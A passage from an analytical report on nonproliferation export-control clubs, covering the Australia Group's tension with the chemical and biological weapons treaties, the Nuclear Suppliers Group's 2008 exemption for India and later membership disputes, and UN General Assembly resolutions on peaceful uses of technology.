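In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. According to the Australia Group's own history, Iraq had bought at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several governments then introduced export controls, but these differed from country to country and buyers tried to get round them. Australia called a meeting in Brussels in 1985 to make the controls consistent, and the group started with 15 countries.

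Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* cites a 1991 CIA estimate that Iraq's chemical weapons caused more than 50,000 Iranian casualties. Iran later became a critic of the group, which had set out to stop the trade that supplied those weapons.

Nonproarchive's *Pages 14-15 from FCO 8-6807* (2023), a summary of a British Foreign Office file, describes an early Australia Group meeting at which 18 countries had, or were introducing, controls on a common list of eight chemicals. Delegates discussed adding thionyl chloride, which is used to make pesticides and medicines as well as nerve gas, but did not reach agreement. They also worked on "warning lists" of chemicals and equipment for industry. When the United States suggested giving the group a "political existence", the others refused.

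The group's lists cover the ingredients of chemical weapons and equipment for chemical plants. Since the early 1990s, they have also covered dangerous microbes and toxins and the equipment for growing them. As in the other clubs, each member keeps "sovereign control" over its own licensing, a principle the Australia Group (2026) reaffirmed after its June meeting in Paris.

### What the treaties promise

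Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, commits the parties to facilitating the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents. The quoted phrase comes from Article IV of the nuclear treaty. The BWC has no inspectors and no body to settle disputes. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues point out that each party therefore decides for itself what Article X requires.

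Article XI of the CWC repeats the promise for chemicals and is more specific about trade. Parties may not maintain restrictions on peaceful chemical trade among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention", even if those restrictions come from another international agreement. They must also review their national rules on chemical trade to make them consistent with the treaty.

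But both treaties also restrict transfers and assistance. Article I of the CWC forbids a party to assist anyone, in any way, in an activity that the treaty bans, and Article VI requires each party to ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors are transferred only for permitted purposes. Article III of the BWC contains a similar ban on transfers and assistance.

A pesticide maker that wants to buy thionyl chloride from a German firm may face export controls that the CWC does not require. The CWC puts this chemical in the least restricted of its three schedules and does not require an export licence for the sale if the buyer's country has joined the treaty. But Germany also belongs to the Australia Group, so the exporter may need a licence, which German officials can refuse. They can also refuse a licence for a corrosion-resistant reaction vessel, although the CWC has no export rules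 for equipment.

### The statement of August 1992

On 6 August 1992, negotiators in Geneva had one day left to settle the text of the CWC. Several delegations still wanted amendments, and some worried about what Article XI would mean while the Australia Group continued. Australia's ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, was presiding over the Conference on Disarmament, where the talks were held. He tried to ease these concerns by reading out a statement on behalf of the group's 22 members, which were Western European and North American countries plus Japan, Australia and New Zealand.

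The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du désarmement* (1992) contains the statement in French. The 22 governments promised to respect Article XI fully and to review their controls on chemicals and related equipment in light of how the treaty was implemented, "with the aim of removing such measures" for parties that fully complied with their obligations. The English wording is quoted from *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an editorial written while officials were preparing for the treaty to take effect.

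Many developing countries took this as a promise that the controls would end for every treaty party in good standing. They had grounds to think so, since O'Sullivan introduced the group as informal consultations that its members had begun because there was no global agreement on export controls. British minister William Waldegrave had described it similarly in January 1989, when he told Parliament that 19 Western countries were coordinating their controls "pending the conclusion" of a convention (Hansard, *chemical weapons control*).

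The wording committed the members to less than that. They promised a review and stated its aim, but they set no date and did not specify who would decide whether a country was in full compliance. The members kept that judgement for themselves, although the obvious candidate was the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections.

Britain was soon describing the pledge more cautiously. In November 1992 an MP asked whether countries that signed the treaty should remain subject to the group's controls. The Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg replied that the group would review its work for consistency with the treaty, and that Britain would seek to maintain effective controls (Hansard, 1992). Article XI already required this consistency of every party. But in August the members had offered to go further, and the editorial urged them to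 start planning how to do so.

The members adjusted the controls but kept them. A chronology by the Federation of American Scientists records that in 1996 they outlined changes to their export laws to fit the treaty and reaffirmed the 1992 statement, but no general exemption for treaty parties followed. In June 2002 the group adopted formal export guidelines. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Australia Group Adopts New CBW Export Control Guidelines* (2002) reported that these were also meant to keep chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. That purpose is reasonable, since a terrorist can buy chemicals in a country that obeys the treaty. But it also gave members a reason to keep requiring licences for sales to such countries indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with the aim they had announced in 1992.

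The members can fairly argue that they complied with the exact wording of the statement. But they had made the statement to win agreement on a treaty, and the governments they were reassuring got much less than they had been encouraged to expect.

### Is the group redundant?

The critics point out that the CWC, unlike the NPT, gives all its parties the same obligations. Each party gives up chemical weapons and lets inspectors into its industry. If the inspectors find nothing wrong, the critics argue, other parties have no grounds for treating its orders as suspicious. Many members of the Australia Group exempt one another from the licences they require of outsiders, so the club creates a second class of parties that does not exist in the treaty.

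Zanders, a researcher on chemical and biological disarmament, wrote that Articles I and XI had come to symbolise the opposed expectations of industrialised and developing countries. In his view, the suppliers' insistence on keeping a separate system "further widened the rift between North and South". Critics also complained of secrecy. IDSA (2008), a defence institute in Delhi, acknowledged that the group had set up a website and begun outreach to non-members, but thought all the supplier clubs were still struggling to show that they had become transparent.

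The Australia Group's members base their defence of export licensing on the duty not to assist. They argue that a government that neglected to check its exports would give "tacit support" to the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction, so licensing fulfils Article I of the CWC. They also consider licensing compatible with Article XI, because it targets only activities the treaty bans. They add that licensing does not replace the treaties and that it encourages legitimate trade.

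This is a good argument for export licences, because a government can hardly ensure that dangerous chemicals go only to peaceful users if it never asks who is buying them. It is a weaker argument for letting a closed group write the list or apply it more lightly to its own members. It also overlooks that a licence intended only to stop weapons can still delay or prevent a legitimate purchase. As with the nuclear group, outsiders cannot easily check how often this happens.

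The critics rely heavily on inspection, but treaty membership does not prove compliance. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and was supposed to have declared and destroyed its whole arsenal. IDSA's *Four Decades of the Australia Group* reports that more than ten years later, after the Assad government fell, the OPCW was still dealing with the country's remaining chemical weapons, and that the group's members commended it for this work. Syria's cheating justifies refusing to supply Syria, but it does not explain why a party with a clean record should face the same licensing system.

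Members could have exempted all parties except those about which the OPCW had raised serious doubts. That would have come closer to the 1992 pledge. But the OPCW can take years to reach a finding, and a supplier with good intelligence would have to keep selling in the meantime.

The charge that the group is redundant is weak for biological goods, because there are no inspections for it to duplicate. The 1992 statement also did not cover biological goods.

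India's position has changed since 2008. It joined the Australia Group in 2018, and the same Delhi institute now reports that other members have recognised the Indian chemical industry's part in maintaining controls. Countries outside the group also use its work. In *Australia's National Statement for CSP 28* (2023), the Australian Government told the CWC's parties that it welcomed other states' use of the group's list of weapons ingredients. Neither India's membership nor this wider use of the list shows whether outsiders think the group has a right to make the rules.

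### Inspections in exchange for cooperation

The dispute did the most damage in the 1990s talks on a protocol that would have added inspections to the BWC. By 1997, a British diplomat was leading the work on compliance and a Chilean ambassador was leading separate work on Article X (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). Developing countries wanted progress on both, which gave them a way to bring up export controls whenever the West brought up inspections.

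The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol. Washington mainly objected that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose its biodefence work and company secrets. It also feared that the text would weaken export controls, so the Australia Group contributed to the failure, but was probably not the decisive cause.

Many developing countries continued to ask for a binding agreement. In October 2002 the Southeast Asian states called for one that was "non-discriminatory", according to the Acronym Institute, and in 2022 Cuba proposed new negotiations on a protocol. These countries still supported international rules, but their dislike of supplier clubs had made them want rules negotiated by everyone. Some may also have hoped to use a protocol against the clubs.

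Meanwhile the parties agreed on language that each side could read in its own way. A text from the Seventh BWC Review Conference reiterates that states should not use the ban on transfers to restrict trade whose purposes are "consistent with the objectives and provisions of the Convention". Australia Group members can accept this because they decide for themselves whether a buyer's purpose is consistent with the Convention.

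The Covid-19 pandemic gave developing countries a more immediate reason to distrust promises of exchange. Rich countries bought up much of the early vaccine supply, and producers restricted exports. In March 2021 Italy used a new EU rule to block about 250,000 doses bound for Australia, and India held back exports for much of that year to vaccinate its own people. India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to waive intellectual property rules for Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, and in 2022 obtained a much narrower waiver. The Australia Group had little to do with the shortage. Its list exempts microbes in the form of a vaccine, but it includes the kind of fermenters a new vaccine factory might need. The episode is better evidence that governments ignore broad promises of cooperation in an emergency than that supplier clubs keep medicine from the poor.

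### The talks in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the BWC's parties set up a working group to consider seven topics, including verification and cooperation under Article X. The group decides by consensus. Its chair submitted the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for adoption that December, but negotiations continued into 2026.

The draft would create two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to organise cooperation. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie on the August session, notes that delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other. This parallel layout reflects the old exchange of security for cooperation.

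Export controls were again among the hardest subjects. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused licence, while exporters insist on their sovereign right to refuse. The chair first asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for a compromise, and a group led by India and Norway then took up the issue along with economic sanctions. India, now a member of the Australia Group, proposed a text drawn largely from the wording of past review conferences and the CWC. On the last day, delegates agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions after rewording it to recall what earlier conferences had said, but they left one of its two sub-paragraphs open. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still described transfer controls as deeply contested in September.

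Other disputes had little to do with supplier clubs. The United States questioned whether verification measures should be legally binding. It also resisted letting donors that are not treaty parties, such as the EU, pay into a cooperation fund. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute if such donors were excluded. Most delegations broadly supported the draft, and Guthrie names only Iran and Russia as objecting to its direction in recent sessions. Developing countries as a whole are therefore not blocking the agreement out of distrust.

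By the end of August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, still warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The working group's final session is due on 7 to 11 December 2026.

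Guthrie also heard individual delegates wonder whether to move the work to another forum, and suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as an obvious choice. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so states would not have to balance security measures against cooperation, but developing countries would lose the clause that has given them a say over export controls.

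## The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exception for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exempted India from its main restriction, although India was a nuclear-armed country that had refused to join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and its 1974 nuclear test had led to the group's creation. By contrast, the Australia Group's members kept requiring licences for exports even to countries that had joined the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

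### The rule of 1992

When the NSG resumed its meetings in 1991, its guidelines still did not cover dual-use goods, and inspectors in Iraq were discovering how much equipment for a secret weapons programme had come from Western firms. Canada and the United States required full-scope safeguards on their exports, but most members still did not. McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* describes how Argentina and Brazil played suppliers off against one another by giving contracts to the less demanding ones.

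In 1992 the members adopted a dual-use list and made full-scope safeguards a condition for new supplies of reactors, fuel and other items on the trigger list. France, which had blocked this condition in the 1970s, joined the NPT that year. The new rule dealt with one of the best-founded complaints of the 1970s, that a country outside the treaty could buy nuclear goods on easier terms than a country inside it. In 1995 the NPT's parties endorsed the same condition when they extended the treaty indefinitely.

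The full guidelines, attached to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), leave two loopholes in the condition. It does not apply to contracts made before 3 April 1992 or, for a country that joined the group later, before it joined. Suppliers may also waive it for items "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities".

Russia used both loopholes to supply India. In the late 1990s it justified a sale of reactors by citing a 1988 agreement, although McGoldrick notes that this was only a general framework with no commitment to supply anything. In 2001 Russia sent fuel for two American-supplied reactors at Tarapur and called it a safety measure. According to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2017), nearly all the other members thought these exports broke the guidelines. Russia suspended the fuel deliveries in 2004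 but resumed them in 2006. By then few governments objected, because the United States was preparing to reopen its own nuclear trade with India.

### Tighter terms for enrichment and reprocessing

The group had always asked its members to use special restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that members refuse to sell them to any country that did not already have working ones. He was reacting to the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

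McGoldrick points out that the proposal would not have stopped Khan, who operated outside the group. No member had sold such technology to a new country since the 1970s. The proposal would therefore have changed little in practice, but some members saw it as a threat to their business, and others thought it would widen the divide between countries with nuclear weapons and those without.

The members turned to criteria instead and agreed on them in June 2011. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011) welcomed them as limiting sales to countries that met their non-proliferation obligations. Among other things, the buyer must:

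- belong to the NPT and comply fully with it;
- not be under investigation by the IAEA's board for a serious breach of safeguards;
- follow the NSG's guidelines and report effective export controls to the UN Security Council;
- have full-scope safeguards and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, or for the time being take part in a regional inspection arrangement that the IAEA's board has approved.

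The regional alternative was included for Argentina and Brazil, which had no additional protocol and did not want one to be compulsory. South Africa, which had one, took their side, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) reported during the talks. Only two regional arrangements existed, the European Union's and the joint agency that Argentina and Brazil had set up in 1991 to inspect each other, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). The Government of Brazil called the decision especially important because the group had recognised its arrangement with Argentina as an alternative to the protocol.

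Like Brazil, Egypt had joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards but not an additional protocol. But it had no regional arrangement to rely on, and no seat in the group from which to ask for another alternative. The 2011 rule has stated criteria, which the exception for India lacked, but members could still shape those criteria to fit themselves.

### India's agreement with the United States

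In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that their countries would cooperate on civil nuclear energy. Hibbs (2024) explains in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that the Bush administration wanted a strategic partnership with India and saw its growing power as a counterweight to China's. India had first tested a nuclear device too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, so the 1992 rule required it to open all its nuclear material to inspectors, which it could not do without opening its weapons programme. The group therefore had to change the rule before American firms could sell India a reactor.

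India offered to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to put only the civilian plants under safeguards. Under the plan described in Srivastava's *NSG Waiver for India* (2008), 14 of India's 22 power reactors, some research facilities and all imported fuel would come under permanent inspection, and the separation would be complete by 2014. Srivastava expected India to build all its future power reactors on the civilian side, so that inspectors would eventually cover about 90 per cent of its facilities. The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008.

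Washington at first considered asking the NSG to relax the rule if India met specific criteria. Hibbs writes that the United States, France and Russia then insisted on a unique exception without conditions or criteria. All three wanted to sell nuclear equipment to India.

### Three days in Vienna

An August meeting of the NSG ended without agreement, and the members met again in Vienna on 4 September. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. They wanted nuclear trade to end if India tested another weapon and a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded a "clean" exemption without either condition.

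The Southeast Missourian's *US India nuclear agreement approved by 45 nation group* reports more than a dozen initial opponents, including China and Japan, but Srivastava lists Japan among the strong supporters. Japan may have supported the exemption in general but disliked the draft, since it later joined the countries that formally recorded their reservations.

India was not a member, but it had a large part in writing the text. On the Friday, small committees drafted language on the disputed points, and the Americans passed each draft to Indian officials, who accepted, changed or rejected it. One of those officials described the procedure to Varadarajan (2008), an Indian journalist who reported from Vienna. No other country outside the group has had comparable influence on its rules. In 2008, the 1977 complaint that the group made decisions about buyers without hearing them still applied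 to every buyer except India.

Three things persuaded the opponents to agree. Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, reaffirmed India's voluntary moratorium on testing in a statement on 5 September. The members were also negotiating criteria for enrichment and reprocessing sales, including NPT membership, and the Americans could argue that these would soon exclude India from such sales anyway. Finally, the opponents came under a lot of pressure. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, lobbied foreign officials by telephone during the talks, and *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India* reports that she made at least two dozen calls in two days.

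Austria, Ireland and New Zealand publicly held out longest against the exemption. China reportedly worked against it privately. Bush telephoned President Hu Jintao before the last session, which the Chinese delegation did not attend. The members adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September. One diplomat told Reuters that "complete silence" followed the decision, and that many felt the Americans had pressured them into it.

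### What the members agreed to

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) contains the exemption, which is about two pages long. It begins with seven steps that India had "voluntarily taken". India had agreed to:

- separate its civilian facilities in stages and declare them to the IAEA;
- conclude a safeguards agreement for them;
- sign an additional protocol covering them;
- refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries without it;
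- run an effective national system of export controls;
- follow the NSG's guidelines and lists;
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty ending the production of material for weapons.

Under the exception, members may sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for civilian facilities under safeguards, even though India does not accept full-scope safeguards. The group's special rules still apply to sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Members tell one another about approved sales of trigger-list items, and the chair consults India about changes to the guidelines.

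The table shows what a country that wants to import a power reactor must open to inspectors under the group's guidelines. It excludes stricter national policies and the two loopholes.

| Buyer | 1978 guidelines | 1992 rule | Since September 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT member such as Malaysia | All its nuclear material, as the treaty requires | All its nuclear material | All its nuclear material |
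| India | The imported reactor and its material | All its nuclear material | The facilities it lists as civilian |
| Pakistan | The imported reactor and its material | All its nuclear material | All its nuclear material |

The exemption has no clause that ends trade if India tests a nuclear weapon. If any member thinks "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", the group will meet and act under its ordinary guidelines. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. But the group decides by consensus, so a single supplier with reactors to sell could keep the trade open. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008), India and the other governments had understood the deal differently, and one side was wrong.

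Congress then approved the US agreement with India by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. Howard Berman, chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, had helped write the missile sanctions imposed on India's space agency in 1992. He agreed to a quick vote after Rice promised to make a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales to countries outside the NPT her "highest priority" in the NSG.

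When the group adopted that restriction in 2011, many Indians thought it had withdrawn part of what it had agreed to give India. The Hindu reported that the new rules would exclude countries outside the NPT. But the exemption had left sensitive exports under the group's special rules, so members could tighten those rules without amending the exemption. Ireland had also said on the day the exemption was adopted that it understood no member intended to sell India such technology.

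### Did the exemption bring India closer to the rules?

Supporters compared the exemption with the realistic alternative of leaving India as it was. India was not going to give up its weapons, and it could not join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state without an amendment that nobody expected. Srivastava therefore thought asking India to sign was a "dead end", and considered the new inspections and India's stricter export controls a net gain whatever one thought of the rest. Rice called the decision a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". India also had a better record on exports than Pakistan, whose leading nuclear scientist had supplied three weapons programmes.

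The exception strengthened export controls, since India could have become a large supplier outside the rules. The inspections are worth less because they are meant to show that a country is not making nuclear weapons, and India openly makes them in plants that inspectors do not visit. The Arms Control Association considered India's additional protocol largely symbolic for this reason. Imported fuel may also help the weapons programme, because India can keep more of its own uranium for military use when it buys fuel for its civilian reactors.

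Critics objected mainly to the exemption's effect on countries inside the treaty. More than 180 countries had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for access to civilian technology, and India now had that access while keeping its weapons. McGoldrick wrote that NPT parties had "good reason to complain", because the group's members had made a mockery of Article IV by giving India and Pakistan the benefits without the obligations. But he did not consider the American exemption the worst case, because Russia had gone ahead without asking for one.

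The commercial benefits to India have been smaller than either side expected. India has signed cooperation agreements with at least ten supplier countries, but the 12 power plants it planned with American and French companies had not materialised by 2024. Hibbs reports that officials in the supplier countries blamed India's rules on liability for accidents more than its position outside the NPT. Some suppliers were also slow to act. *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026) reports that Australia agreed to sell India uranium only in July 2026. An NPT member comparing its treatment with India's would find more inequality in the rules than in the number of reactors delivered.

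### Pakistan and the Chinese reactors

Pakistan had made clear since 2005 that it wanted the same treatment as India, and it pressed Washington for a similar exemption and its own civil nuclear agreement. McGoldrick urged the United States to refuse because of Pakistan's "appalling" record. The difference in records is a sound reason to treat the two countries differently. But the group had not written down what record would qualify a country, so Pakistan could say that India had really qualified through its friendship with the United States.

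Pakistan got its reactors from China instead. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it declared that a 1991 agreement with Pakistan covered two power reactors at Chashma, one of which China had already supplied, and that it would keep supplying them. It did not mention any other reactors. In 2010 it announced two more at the same site and said the 1991 agreement covered these too. The United States formally disputed this, and China produced no contract to support its claim. By 2017 NSG members had stopped pursuing the matter at their meetings, and China was building further reactors at Karachi.

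China seems to have planned these sales before India received its exception, so the exception probably did not cause them. Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China intended to export more reactors and would announce them only after the American agreement with India had gone through. The exception gave China a good time to announce the sales and made it harder for the United States to object. China also used the same loophole that Russia had used a decade before, so the 1992 rule would have been at risk even without the exception.

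The procedures also differed. The United States asked the other members for permission, which they gave under heavy pressure, while China never asked. McGoldrick wanted the members to make China apply for an exemption and then reject the application, but the NSG has no way to settle a dispute about its guidelines or punish a member that ignores them.

### Treaty members and the Non-Aligned Movement

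The countries that objected most openly in Vienna were small, rich and strongly attached to the NPT. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also belonged to the group, and any of them could have blocked the exemption, but they let it pass. They may not have liked it, but this suggests that they minded it less than new demands on themselves, since in the talks on enrichment they held out for years and won a concession.

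The Non-Aligned Movement was in an awkward position because India was a leading member, while most other members had accepted full-scope safeguards. At the 2010 NPT review conference, the Movement opposed a statement that would have made the additional protocol the standard for safeguards. The exemption had weakened the case for such a statement, because some of the suppliers that had just waived the existing standard for India, which has nuclear weapons, now wanted a stricter one for countries without them.

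Pretorius, a South African political scientist, describes South Africa's nuclear diplomacy as a response to a "politics of denial" among the suppliers. In her account, South Africa wants to expose this denial, or at least work with the suppliers to limit how it affects South Africa and other members of the Movement. This helps explain why South Africa belongs to the NSG while objecting to some of its rules, and why it defended Argentina and Brazil over a protocol it had signed itself.

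The comparison with India helped Iran argue its case. Iran had joined the NPT, yet the suppliers refused it enrichment technology that the treaty does not forbid, while they sold reactors to India, which had stayed out of the treaty and built a bomb. But Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors and bought from Khan's network, which weakens the comparison. Egypt faced no such finding of a secret weapons programme, so the comparison is stronger in its case.

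### The applications for membership

The exemption let India buy nuclear goods but gave it no vote on the group's rules. India applied to join the group in 2016, and Pakistan applied that same year with China's encouragement. The members had agreed in 2001 on five factors to consider when judging an applicant. One is compliance with the NPT, but the factors are not strict requirements, and France was a founding member while still outside the treaty.

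The United States pressed hard for a decision before President Barack Obama left office. At the June 2016 meeting in Seoul, the members agreed only to continue discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting countries outside the NPT, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). Wang Qun, head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said that applicants must have signed the treaty. He called this requirement "a pillar, not something that China set", according to ARY News' *China rejects bending rule for India to join nuclear club*.

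China had mixed motives for opposing India's membership. During the talks on the exemption, it had asked for "non-discrimination", which many members took to mean equal treatment for Pakistan. By 2015 it was saying that it would not support India as long as the United States kept China out of the Missile Technology Control Regime. It insisted on NPT membership only later, a condition that would exclude Pakistan too. Some participants and Indian diplomats thought that China did not want to help a rival, particularly one that might use membership to support its claim to a permanent seat on the Security Council. NDTV reported that a number of other countries also opposed India's entry in 2016 because it had not signed the NPT.

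Later that year Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group and now heads the IAEA, tried to break the deadlock. Working with the Americans, he drafted criteria that could apply to all future candidates outside the NPT, and India agreed in principle that, once admitted, it would not block Pakistan. The proposal failed after one government objected to the procedure and others suspected that the draft criteria favoured India.

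India wants the members to judge its application on its own record, while Pakistan, which has also applied, wants the same criteria to apply to every applicant. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a commentary in Pakistan's The News International, also argues for equal criteria. Each country prefers the procedure that gives it the better chance. Members also worry that whichever country joined first would veto the other, and a promise not to do so would be an exception to the consensus rule.

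Hibbs found in 2024 that a significant number of members did not want India or Pakistan to join. An official from one of those members complained that India had been "difficult" in the three other clubs, all of which it had joined by 2018. Jordan and Namibia, which belong to the NPT and had kept to it, had also applied. The group had made no decision on any applicant since 2018, so they were waiting alongside India and Pakistan, which had rejected the treaty.

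India's government told parliament in July 2025 that its application to join the group was still under consideration and that it had no plan to sign the NPT. In the Department of Atomic Energy's *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (2025), the government says that no member explicitly opposes India but some have raised "procedural objections", and that as a non-member it is not privy to the group's discussions. The group's statement to the NPT review conference in May 2026, delivered by Tropepi, did not mention the applications. In June 2026 India was still collecting expressions of support, such as Slovakia's promise of a "constructive approach", reported in India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

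### Exclusion or exception?

India's behaviour suggests that exclusion causes resentment, and that admission can end much of it. For about thirty years India denounced the suppliers as an unjust cartel. Its attitude changed in the 2000s as it drew closer to the United States, and after the exemption Singh celebrated the end of "the technology denial regime", although the regime continued for everyone else. India had objected to the rules as discriminatory in principle, but it stopped objecting once they discriminated in its favour, and it now wants to help run the group.

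Under the 1992 rule, countries inside the NPT qualified for reactors and fuel by doing what the treaty asked, so exclusion cannot explain their grievance. In 2008 they lost the assurance that countries outside the treaty would have to do the same. The unfairness is easy to show from the texts, but how far it lowered their trust is much less certain. The sharpest complaints on their behalf came from American analysts and from governments such as Ireland's, while the developing countries with a vote used it to protect their own interests.

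Pakistan and China say that general criteria for exemptions would have solved the problem. Criteria would have made the group look less arbitrary, and a country refused an exemption would at least have known why. But any criteria that India could meet would have had to accept nuclear weapons outside the NPT. Every other country could then have expected to build a bomb, behave well for some years and buy reactors. A one-off exception avoids making that offer openly, which is a respectable argument for it, though probably not why the United States, France and Russia wanted one. Pakistan would have gained from general criteria, while Malaysia or Egypt would have had more reason to ask why they had joined the treaty.

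## The United Nations votes on peaceful uses of technology

In November 2021 China took the complaint about supplier clubs to the United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote and the clubs' members are a minority. *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021), an article in the Chinese state press, describes the draft resolution as the first arms control measure China had proposed at the UN in 30 years. Pakistan and Yugoslavia had already promoted a UN resolution on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy in 1977, but China's text was broader. It drew on the peaceful-use promises in the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties and applied them to materials, equipment and technology in general.

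Resolutions like this one are not binding. They are useful as evidence because each government has to take a public position on a text that criticises the clubs. The evidence is crude, though, because a government votes on the whole text and may have reasons that have little to do with the clubs.

### Four resolutions in five years

The UN General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* on 24 December 2021, and further resolutions under the same title in December 2022 and December 2024. The last column of the table shows the number of UN members that neither voted nor abstained.

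| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Not taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 30 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 18 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 11 |

Support grew by 27 votes in three years, while abstentions fell by eight and the number of governments not taking part fell by 19. So most of the new votes probably came from governments that had missed the first vote, which fell on Christmas Eve, rather than from governments that had changed their minds. Still, 2024 was the first time that more than half of all UN members voted in favour.

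The number of governments voting against the text stayed at 53, but the group changed. Argentina abstained in 2022 and voted against in 2024, so at least one other government must have stopped opposing it.

The Assembly did not vote in 2025 because it had put the subject on the agenda of its session beginning in September 2026. Its disarmament committee approved a new Chinese draft at the end of October 2026, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). The full Assembly adopted it in early December. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, 万 and 曹 (2026) quote the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the resolution had again passed with a high vote. He gave no figures, so his statement does not show whether support is still growing.

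### Harsher criticism, smaller demands

Maletta and colleagues compared the first three texts and found that the criticism of suppliers had become harsher, while the demands on the clubs had become more moderate.

In 2021 and 2022 the Assembly noted with concern that undue restrictions on exports "persist". In 2024 it called them "increasing" and singled out "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law", a phrase UN diplomats use for sanctions without Security Council approval. It also objected to attempts to impose such measures through "non-proliferation control arrangements", meaning the supplier clubs.

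The UN General Assembly's 2022 resolution called for the clubs to be transparent and "open to participation by all states". Taken literally, this would have let India and Pakistan into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although China had insisted since 2016 that applicants must first sign the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution asks only that the clubs be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", which allows every club to keep its admission rules.

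China's own proposals shrank in the same way. In 2022 it wanted the Assembly to consider negotiating a universal framework for export controls, and suggested a group of government experts or an open working group to promote peaceful uses. Two years later, in *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) said the aim was to protect every member state's right to the peaceful use of science and technology and to strengthen the UN's role. It no longer called for a new framework or group, and instead asked that developing countries be guaranteed a part in making the rules. The most specific step in the 2024 resolution is that governments might explore "formulating guiding principles as appropriate".

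The more modest text may have made it easier for hesitant governments to vote in favour. Brazil, for instance, abstained in 2022 and supported the resolution in 2024. But the harsher language on sanctions could just as easily have deterred some of these governments, and the vote totals are not enough to separate the two effects.

In the 2024 text, the Assembly goes further than any of the treaties by recognising the "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes. The NPT gives its version of this right only to its parties, and only so far as they keep to its ban on spreading weapons. By the Assembly's wording, Pakistan, which has never joined the treaty, has the same right as Malaysia, which gave up the option of nuclear weapons to get it. In the 1970s Malaysia complained, among other things, that countries outside the treaty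 got their reactors on easier terms, and the Assembly's wording would not fix that.

The Assembly balanced this right with a warning against abusing it for proliferation, and it urged governments to act "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations". Its main demand is that they not maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". This wording is close to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention and has the same weakness, because each supplier decides for itself whether its restrictions are compatible. The United States could therefore comply, by its own reading, without changing any of its restrictions.

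### What governments told the secretary-general

The first resolution asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United Nations published them in June 2022 in a 78-page report, which included submissions from the United States, Britain and the European Union as well as from the resolution's supporters.

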